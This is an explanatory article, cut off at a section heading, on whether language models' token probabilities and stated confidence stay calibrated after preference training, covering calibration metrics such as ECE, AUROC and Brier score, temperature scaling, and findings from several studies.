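# Does the confidence that language models state track correctness after preference training?

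## What does it mean for a model's confidence to track correctness?

A language model can state its confidence in an answer, for example by writing "I am 90% sure". Researchers can also measure its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Either measure is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, which researchers can check with an answer key. For example, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be correct.

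The question matters because models make mistakes in fluent, assured prose, and readers who cannot check everything need some guide to what to check. It has become a research topic partly because of preference training, which developers of assistants usually apply after a model has learned to predict text. This training steers the model towards responses that people, or other models standing in for people, judge to be better. Several studies since 2022 have reported that it harms calibration.

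For about fifty years, psychologists have studied whether people's confidence tracks their correctness. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a report on human judgment, gives a typical test question, "Which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal?" According to the report, when people say they have a 90% chance of being right on moderately difficult questions, they are typically right only about 75% of the time. The terms researchers now use to describe overconfidence in models come largely from this work.

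### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers can measure a model's confidence as a number in several ways. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) illustrates them with one arithmetic problem given to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The problem is 952 − 55, and the model correctly answers 897.

| Signal | What the model receives | What the researcher records |
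|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The question | The probability of "897" as the answer |
| P(True) | The question, the answer 897, and a prompt to judge it true or false | The probability of the token "True" |
| Stated confidence, as a number | The question, and a request for an answer with a confidence | The text "61%" |
| Stated confidence, in words | The same request, with words for the levels | The text "medium" |

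Token probability needs no extra prompting. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step its output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability a model assigns to an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Each of these is at most one, so long answers get low probabilities regardless of their quality. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers often compensate by taking the $T$-th root of the product, where $T$ is the number of tokens.

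A bigger problem than length is that a correct claim can be worded in many ways, and the product measures how likely the model was to write those exact words. If a model splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", each wording gets a lower probability than the answer they share. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this by labelling the candidate answers (A), (B), (C) and reading the probability of each letter. Much of the evidence on token probabilities uses this multiple-choice format, but it only requires the model to compare the printed options with each other. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse.

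P(True) comes closer to measuring a model's confidence that one particular answer is right. The model first answers the question. Then it receives the question again with that answer marked as a proposal, followed by two options, (A) True and (B) False, and the researcher records the probability on "True". A correct answer should get a high P(True) however it is worded. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly sat near 50% and was poorly calibrated, but that it improved with examples. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) applies the method to ten models.

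A model's stated confidence is part of the text it generates. A typical prompt, from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), asks for a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the guess is correct. If the model states its confidence in words, researchers have to convert the words into numbers before scoring them. Lin and colleagues used five levels, each covering a fifth of the scale, and assigned each level its midpoint. Tian and colleagues tried two ways of converting phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". One took its values from a social-media survey of 123 people. The other assigned each phrase the model's accuracy when it used that phrase on a separate set of questions. The second method also corrects the model's calibration, so good scores may partly reflect that correction.

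Most users see only the model's text, so stated confidence is the only one of these signals available to them. Researchers often face a similar limit. Tian and colleagues could not get token probabilities from several commercial models, so they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer to estimate the model's probability for it.

A finding about one confidence signal may not apply to another, so a claim that "the model's confidence" got better or worse means little unless it specifies the signal. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three signals in five small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family: stated confidence, agreement among sampled answers, and a classifier trained on the models' internal activations. The pooled rank correlation between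 stated confidence and the other two was 0.086, which is close to none. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models, and the signals may agree more in larger models.

### The stages of training

The claim also has to include the stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete modern example, because the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released the data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every stage.

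Pretraining is the first stage of training and produces the base model. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run, and after each batch an algorithm shifted the model's probabilities towards the tokens that had come next in the text. The training penalty is the negative log-likelihood. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that its expected value is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Pretraining therefore pushes token probabilities towards calibration, at least on text like the training text.

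A base model may continue a question instead of answering it, so developers next apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good example responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, in which this stage uses the same next-token penalty as pretraining but applies it to a curated set of well-formed answers.

Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons between responses instead of from text to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the better of two responses to a prompt. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring responses, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves,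 raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Both methods train the model to produce responses that win comparisons, and no longer train it to match frequencies.

The "human" in these names can mislead, because some preference data involve no human judgment. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO data include 125,000 pairs that no person or model judged. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote each chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the bigger model's answer is better. For other pairs, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged the responses. Results from such a model concern preference training as developers now practise it, which is not quite the same as training on what people like.

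The remaining stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), suits tasks where a program can check the result. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem and earns a reward if its final answer matches the answer key. A right answer earns the same reward whether the model was sure of it or guessed, unless the designers add a term for confidence.

Olmo 3's reasoning and chat models went through these stages in the order given here, but other developers reorder or skip them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model that went through reinforcement learning before DPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that projects aimed at verifiable rewards often skip preference training. The Olmo team also trained a variant by applying RLVR directly to the base model.

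If a researcher finds that a finished assistant is worse calibrated than its base model, any one or more of the training stages in between could be the cause. Measuring calibration at every checkpoint helps identify which. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this for three open base models, including Olmo 3, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies another model with weights available from each major stage. Most of the older evidence compares only the base model and the finished assistant.

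### Calibration and how to score it

Suppose that a model answers $N$ questions. Each answer $i$ has a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and a result $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as the condition that, for every value $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

so that of 100 answers given at 0.8, about 80 should be right. With finite data hardly any two answers may share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort answers into bins, say 0.8 to 0.9, and compare averages. For bin $b$, with $n_b$ answers, write $\text{acc}_b$ for the share of right answers and $\text{conf}_b$ for the mean confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

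$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The value depends somewhat on how the researcher draws the bins, one of several weaknesses of ECE as an instrument.

Because of the absolute value, ECE records the size of an error and drops its direction. Psychologists have usually wanted the direction. Juslin, Winman and Olsson describe the human finding as a difference: on items such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, mean subjective probability exceeds the proportion of correct answers. As a formula, the overconfidence score is

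$$\text{OC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

and a negative score means underconfidence. The score can never be larger in size than ECE. The two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction, and they part when errors cancel. Take a model that gives 90% to half its answers and 50% to the other half, and is right 70% of the time in both halves. Its overconfidence score is 0 and its ECE is 0.2. A low overconfidence score by itself is thus weak evidence of calibration.

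Neither number measures discrimination, which is a model's ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Writers on the subject often conflate it with calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense open their case for reporting calibration with two models that are both right 90% of the time, one of which marks its errors with low confidence, and they say calibration is the property that separates the two. But a model can be perfectly calibrated without marking any of its errors, if it has a confidence of 0.7 on every answer and gets 70% of them right. They correctly describe such a model as perfectly calibrated a few paragraphs later.

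The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from signal detection, but the quantity has a plain meaning, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

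A value of 1 means that every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. Ties get half credit, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out. This matters a good deal for language models, because many of them use only a few round numbers, which makes ties common.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. *Beyond ECE* (2026) states that changing the confidences without changing their order therefore leaves AUROC unchanged. A model that gave 2% to all its right answers and 1% to all its wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC but, if it was usually right, a very poor ECE.

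The Brier score responds to both properties. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts. In the form now common for models it is the mean squared distance between confidence and result:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Ghosh and colleagues split it into parts with a method that Murphy, writing on weather forecasts, published in 1973. When all the answers in a bin share one confidence, and $\text{acc}$ is the overall accuracy,

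$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - \text{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Resolution is the gain from sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy. The uncertainty term depends only on the fraction of answers that are correct, so changing the confidences does not affect it.

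### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 800 right. Model A states 99% confidence in 600 of its answers, of which 570 are right, and 95% confidence in the other 400, of which 230 are right. Model B states 80% confidence in every answer.

Model A is badly overconfident. When it states 99% confidence, 95% of its answers are right, a gap of 0.04. When it states 95%, only 57.5% are right, a gap of 0.375. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.174. Confidence exceeds accuracy at both levels, so the overconfidence score is also 0.174. Model B scores zero on both measures because exactly 80% of its answers are right, which matches its stated confidence.

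AUROC compares each of A's 800 right answers with each of its 200 wrong ones, which makes 160,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 570 × 170 = 96,900 pairs. The two tie in 570 × 30 + 230 × 170 = 56,200 pairs, which each count as half. A's AUROC is therefore (96,900 + 28,100) / 160,000 ≈ 0.78. Model B's AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

| | ECE | Overconfidence score | Brier score | AUROC |
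|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.183 | 0.78 |
| Model A, relabelled | 0 | 0 | 0.126 | 0.78 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |

A's raw confidences score worse than B's on every measure except AUROC, but they are easy to correct. Someone who has graded these answers can replace A's 99% with 95% and its 95% with 57.5%. The order of the two levels stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change, but the calibration error falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.126, well below B's.

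Relabelling cannot improve B, because B uses only one label and that label is already the best single number, the overall accuracy of 80%. In the decomposition, both models start from an uncertainty of 0.16. A's sorting subtracts 0.034, but its poor labels add 0.057. B does no sorting, so nothing is subtracted.

The repair requires a set of graded answers and holds only for similar questions. Someone who lacks those graded answers for model A and believes its stated 95% will accept 400 answers, of which 170 are wrong. Calibration therefore matters most to people who have to take the numbers at face value. Those who can keep a track record should care more about discrimination, because no later step can add it to the same confidence numbers. This difference also matters when choosing which answers to review.

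*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, presents a contrived case like Model B, in which replacing every top probability with the average accuracy reduces ECE to zero but removes the useful information. Real models come close to this. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, about half the 0.068 for agreement among sampled answers, so it looked better by the usual measure. But its resolution was also half as large (0.032 against 0.064), and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because stated confidence clustered near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, stated confidence after recalibration never rose above 50%.

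Training can also move the two properties in opposite directions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems with better confidence statements attached. Each target confidence was the average of the model's success rate over 50 tries at that problem and the correctness of the particular try. On mathematics benchmarks both properties improved, with ECE falling from 0.344 to 0.142 and AUROC rising from 0.719 to 0.799. On eight benchmarks of other kinds, ECE improved from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC worsened from 0.657 to 0.612. Reporting only ECE would have hidden that decline. This was supervised training aimed at confidence, so it is no evidence about preference training, but it does show that neither property can serve as a proxy for the other.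 The claim that preference training makes confidence track correctness less well therefore needs to be tested separately for each property.

### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

The effect of training is measured by scoring one signal, such as token probability, before and after. Comparing two signals from the same finished model is a different measurement. Tian and colleagues did both. They found that token probabilities were generally worse calibrated in the chat version of Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, than in the base version. They also compared signals within individual assistants. For the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, stated confidence was better calibrated on trivia questions than probabilities estimated from repeated samples, with an ECE of 0.068 compared with 0.140.

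The second result does not show that RLHF moved the model's calibration from its probabilities into its words, because the comparison within ChatGPT has no score for stated confidence before RLHF. If both signals had an ECE of 0.05 before training, and training raised it to 0.140 for the probabilities and 0.068 for stated confidence, then stated confidence would be the better signal in the finished model even though training had made it worse.

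A base model's stated confidence can be hard to measure. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare a base model with its instruction-trained version on stated confidence, using five verbal labels from "certain" to "no idea". The base model almost always followed the format, but it used essentially only the two extreme labels. Under rules they had set in advance, they rejected the signal and did not make the comparison. The earliest usable baseline for stated confidence may often be the checkpoint after SFT. Token probabilities and P(True) do not have this problem, which is one reason the evidence on them is older and cleaner.

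Comparing a model's calibration before and after training can mislead, because training changes its answers as well as its confidence. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer both before and after training, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, its overconfidence score halves from 0.2 to 0.1 even though its confidence hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping GPT-3's original answers fixed and training only its confidence in them. Studies of preference training can rarely do the same, so they should report accuracy alongside every calibration figure.

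There is little public calibration data to compare for the most widely used models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The exception they name is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which showed calibration before and after RLHF.

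## What does preference training do to token probabilities?

Base models usually have well-calibrated token probabilities on questions with short answers. Researchers have repeatedly reported since 2022 that preference training tends to push those probabilities towards 0 and 1 faster than accuracy improves. They are less certain how much of the damage a simple rescaling can undo. That depends on whether the training has only made the probabilities too extreme or has also made them worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

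### Why next-token training favours calibration

The pretraining penalty, the negative log-likelihood, is also known as log loss, and it leaves a miscalibrated model room to improve. Suppose a model puts 70% on its favourite answer to each of many questions, and the favourite is right only 60% of the time. Counting only whether the favourite is right, the average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

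If the model lowered its favourite answer from 70% to 60% and shared the freed probability among the other answers in proportion, the average penalty would fall to 0.673, the lowest that any confidence could give. The miscalibration therefore adds about 0.023 to the penalty per question. Giving the favourite 60% wherever it now has 70% would remove this excess, and the model should learn such a simple rule from training that keeps lowering the penalty.

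Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended this reasoning to free-form answers. They group a model's possible outputs by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and add up the probability of every wording $z$ that a grouping function $B$ assigns to meaning $k$:

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

In practice they sample 50 answers to each question and take the share that has the most common meaning as the model's confidence.

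They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no remapping of its confidences, such as changing every 70% to 60%, would lower its loss. To apply this to real models, they assume that after pretraining, no improvement remains that the model could easily learn. The assumption is plausible because developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, but existing proofs cover only weaker versions of it.

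Whether a remapping is easy to learn depends on the question. To make a "Paris" answer less likely, the model has to adjust its first token, which it can do only if it can predict from the question alone how likely its answer is to mean "Paris". Base models should therefore be calibrated on questions they answer straight away. SFT should be able to preserve this calibration because it uses the same penalty as pretraining. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, but it doesn't rule it out, so their effect has to be measured.

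Nakkiran and colleagues expect the argument to fail on text unlike the training text, such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions. But Kadavath and colleagues found large base models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the possible answers.

### The first measurements

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They used every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark, along with MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and questions on logic and long reading passages. When the answer options were lettered, the largest models were well calibrated on all of these, and calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

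"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" includes a quick extra experiment on an assistant that Anthropic had made from the paper's base models with RLHF. The assistant's calibration curves looked very poor, but rescaling its probabilities with a single number, a temperature of 2.5, largely fixed them on three evaluations. The researchers cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature could not repair.

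A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known. For a subset of MMLU, it plots the probability the model gave each option, A to D, against how often that option was correct. The base model's probabilities generally matched the frequencies, but the match was much worse after post-training. A change in ability is unlikely to be the reason, because the base model scored 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0% on a separate collection of multiple-choice exam questions. But the report gives no results for a checkpoint between the two, so the fine-tuning before RLHF may have contributed.

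### What a temperature can repair

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues studied on image classifiers, divides a model's raw scores by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to one:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. The favourite option stays the favourite, so accuracy does not change.

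A hypothetical base model answers 300 questions with two options each. It assigns its chosen answer a probability of 60% on 100 questions, 70% on another 100 and 90% on the rest, and its accuracy in each group matches that probability. If training raises every probability to the power 2.5 and rescales each pair to sum to 1, the three confidences become 73%, 89% and 99.6%, but the answers stay the same. Applying a temperature of 2.5 then restores the original confidences.

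Suppose instead that training leaves the model with 99% confidence in every answer, and 73.3% of the 300 answers are right. A temperature of about 4.54 lowers the confidence from 99% to 73.3%, which removes the calibration error but leaves every answer with the same confidence.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.180 | 0.67 |
| Sharpened | 0.141 | 0.201 | 0.67 |
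| Sharpened, then T = 2.5 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.67 |
| 99% on everything | 0.257 | 0.261 | 0.50 |
| 99% on everything, then T = 4.54 | 0 | 0.196 | 0.50 |

When questions have two options, rescaling by a temperature never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence, so AUROC does not change. With three or more options, some answers can change order because the result also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, and AUROC may rise or fall slightly. But two questions with identical option probabilities will have identical probabilities at every temperature, so rescaling cannot restore a difference that training has erased.

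### Why preference training sharpens

Besides rewarding high scores from the reward model, standard RLHF charges a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The distribution that balances the two best has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reward $r$ rises in proportion to the logarithm of the answer's original probability, so that $r = c \ln \pi_0$, then training gives $\pi \propto \pi_0^{\,1+c/\beta}$. This only sharpens the original distribution, and a temperature of $1 + c/\beta$ undoes it completely. The reward could roughly take this form if raters prefer correct answers, because a calibrated base model tends to give correct answers more probability. The sharpening therefore doesn't require a reward model biased towards confident-sounding text. If the reward instead depends on something unrelated to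 the original probabilities, the result is not a power of $\pi_0$, and no single temperature reverses the distortion.

One temperature worked on three evaluations, which suggests that Anthropic's early RLHF did little more than sharpen the base model's token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues also note that in earlier tests for gender bias, RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

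DPO's loss leads to the same place. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w)/\pi_0(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)/\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one response, and the training data reflect that split faithfully. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals 0.7, which means that the ratio inside the logarithm equals $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, that is about 4,800. If the starting model found the two responses equally likely, the ideal DPO model prefers one by 4,800 to 1, on the strength of a 70% preference. If each pair comes with only one verdict, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap grows.

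Real training stops well short of this. The factor is also spread across the tokens of a long response, so over 200 tokens it comes to about 4% per token. In a single-letter answer, the whole factor would apply to one token.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this effect preference collapse and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions that were not in the preference data. The preference-trained models they tested had ECEs between 14.2% and 20.1%. Further fine-tuning on questions with answer keys, partly with a term that penalises calibration error, reduced these to between 2.4% and 6.5%. This shows that the miscalibration is reversible, but it is weaker evidence that preference collapse causes it, because training on answered questions would probably improve calibration whatever the cause.

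### Choosing an answer and choosing a format

A low probability on the letter "B" can mean that the model doubts the answer. It can also mean that the model was likely to begin with something else, such as "Let's think step by step". He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate the two by writing the probability of a response as a product:

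$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

Here $F$ is the format, for example starting directly with a letter. If a model has a 50% chance of starting with a letter, and chooses B 80% of the time when it does, the probability of "B" is only 40%. The probability of the format was estimated by having the model answer in the form "(B)" and recording the probability of the opening bracket.

Without worked examples, Llama base models looked underconfident on MMLU because they often did not begin their answers with a letter. Five worked examples fixed the format, and the models' confidence then matched their accuracy. The chat assistants built on these models readily began with a letter but were overconfident with or without examples, so their overconfidence lies in the choice among answers rather than the format. Averaged over seven tasks, every assistant had a higher ECE than its base model,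 at every size from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

He et al. then trained Llama-1 7B on a toy task, picking the option that contains a given word, and varied which aspects of the response the training signal targeted. In one DPO run, the two responses in each pair gave the same option in different formats, "(A)" and "It's (A)". Accuracy on the toy task rose from 70% to 96%, and the model's calibration on MMLU stayed close to that of the base model with examples. Another run, in which the format was the same but the options differed, caused the worst overconfidence on MMLU of the six schemes tested, although the toy task is unrelated to MMLU's subjects.

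SFT on the choice of option also produced overconfidence. This is compatible with the claim that log loss protects calibration, because log loss rewards calibration on the training data. The model reached 100% accuracy on the toy task, so near-certainty was the right confidence there, but the model was also nearly certain on other questions, where that confidence was unwarranted.

### The stage at which it happens

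Two studies have looked for the training stage responsible for miscalibration in Zephyr, an assistant built from the base model Mistral-7B by SFT and then DPO. One, by He and colleagues, measured the probabilities of answer letters on MMLU without worked examples. Confidence barely moved during SFT and rose sharply during DPO. The other, by Nakkiran and colleagues, sampled free-form answers and grouped them by meaning. It found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. The two studies agree despite using quite different measurements, but they concern much the same base model and recipe, so they are closer to one case than to two independent ones.

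In the other pipeline that He and colleagues followed, which applied SFT and then RLHF to Llama-1 7B, confidence rose at both stages. The SFT version of Mistral was the only fine-tuned model they tested that kept its base model's calibration. Preference training added overconfidence in both pipelines, but in the Llama pipeline SFT had already caused some.

Nakkiran and colleagues also ran a much broader comparison, with more than 650 evaluations. They tested base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and other models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a word or in a full sentence. This was true even of models with less than a billion parameters, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models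 were better calibrated in the multiple-choice format. Many of the instruction-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. The comparison shows how common miscalibration is after instruction training, but mostly doesn't identify which training stage caused it.

### When a base model reasons first

Base models are well calibrated on mathematics when they answer directly, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that they become underconfident when they write out their reasoning first. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the most common final answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. If 30 of the 50 samples agree on an answer, the model's confidence is 60%. If such answers are nearly always right, that confidence is about 40 points too low.

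The theory predicts that calibration will break down when a model has to work through a problem, because the model cannot predict at the first word which answer it will reach and so has no easy way to learn the correction. To check this, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers. Where the add-on predicted well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

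When a base model reasons before answering, its probabilities start out too flat, so some sharpening could bring them closer to its accuracy. The instruction-trained models that reasoned first were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on a harder set of competition-style problems.

### One model, three training methods

Finished assistants differ in both training data and training method. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) held the data fixed by training separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 35,000 examples, using SFT, GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm) and DPO for 1,600 steps each. On classification tasks, they measured the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. On mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", which is close to P(True).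 The averages over seven tasks were as follows.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT did best by a wide margin on both calibration and discrimination. According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the table supports this only in comparison with SFT. Compared with the starting model, both improved ECE, and only DPO worsened AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the better ECE to higher accuracy. Higher accuracy accounts for most of the improvement under GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, but for less of it under DPO.

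The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show what such training does to a well-calibrated model. It also trained on correctness rather than on preferences in the ordinary sense. GRPO rewarded correct answers, and DPO used pairs of a correct label and a random wrong one or, for the mathematics and trivia answers, a correct answer and a blank. The experiment does isolate the effect of the training objective. With the same examples, log loss produced far better probabilities than GRPO or DPO.

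Xie and colleagues sorted each task's answers by confidence into ten equal groups. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the starting model's average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the groups, yet accuracy rose steadily across those nine, from 65% to almost 100%. The sharpened probabilities still separated good answers from bad ones, but the differences lay beyond the third decimal place.

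After GRPO, the trivia results were even more extreme. In the five least confident groups, the model gave its answers a probability of about 1% or less, though between 14% and 44% of them were right. In the four most confident groups, it gave them nearly 100%, and 79% to 96% were right. The errors at the two ends nearly cancelled, leaving mean confidence at about 50% and accuracy at 54%. The overconfidence score was therefore slightly negative, even though ECE was 0.191. Where confidence can fall below 50%, as with P(True), sharpening creates underconfidence at the bottom of the scale as well as overconfidence at the top, so the overconfidence score does not always reveal it. Discrimination on this task improved, with AUROC rising from 0.829 to 0.869.

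Probabilities this extreme are awkward to use even if they rank answers well. In another test, a program looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the search rate only from 25% to 31% for the starting model, but from 2% to 84% for the SFT version. With the SFT version, an operator could choose almost any rate in between.

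### Mostly sharpening, but not uniform

Most of this evidence suggests that preference training sharpens the probabilities and leaves discrimination largely intact. After Kadavath and colleagues applied their temperature, the RLHF model's answers at higher confidence were right more often, so training cannot have erased the differences in confidence between right and wrong answers. GRPO left average AUROC unchanged. The fall under DPO comes almost entirely from GSM8K, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629, while the changes on the other six tasks nearly cancel out. No temperature could reverse that drop, but the estimate rests on few errors because only about 6% of the model's GSM8K answers were wrong.

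The case is still incomplete because the work on GPT-4, the Llama assistants and Zephyr focused on calibration. A model can lose some of its base model's ability to separate correct from incorrect answers and still keep enough for its calibration curve to look good after rescaling.

The sharpening also varies by task. For Llama-2-Chat 70B, He and colleagues looked for the temperature that brought the assistant's probabilities closest to those of its base model. The best temperature ranged from 1.25 for elementary science questions to 3.62 for judging whether online comments are toxic. It was 1.33 for film reviews, which also have only two possible labels. At these temperatures, 95% confidence in a label should become 90% for a film review and 69% for a comment. Ranking a mixed batch of these answers by raw probability will therefore put many of them in the wrong order, even if the order within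 each task is perfect.

Using a single temperature for every subject can therefore worsen calibration on some of them. On MMLU's professional law questions, the temperature of 2.5 from Anthropic's experiment cut the assistant's ECE from 31% to 8%. On high-school psychology, where the assistant had been fairly well calibrated, it raised ECE from 6% to 16%. Fitting a separate temperature to each subject brought both below 5%. He et al. needed only five examples per subject because they fitted the temperatures to the base model's probabilities rather than to right and wrong answers. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also uses the base model as the reference and leaves the assistant's parameters unchanged. Both methods require access to the base model and to the assistant's probabilities.

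## What does preference training do to the confidence a model states?

Preference training tends to raise the confidence that models state. Its effect on calibration is less consistent because it often makes the answers more accurate too, and the two changes push expected calibration error (ECE) in opposite directions.

Two well-known results seem to conflict. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that several preference-trained models stated confidence that was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). Leng, Huang and colleagues reported in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) that preference training makes stated confidence worse calibrated.

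Both results can be true, because Tian and colleagues compared two signals within finished models, while Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after training. The detailed figures in both papers are also more mixed than their headline results.

### Two signals in the same model

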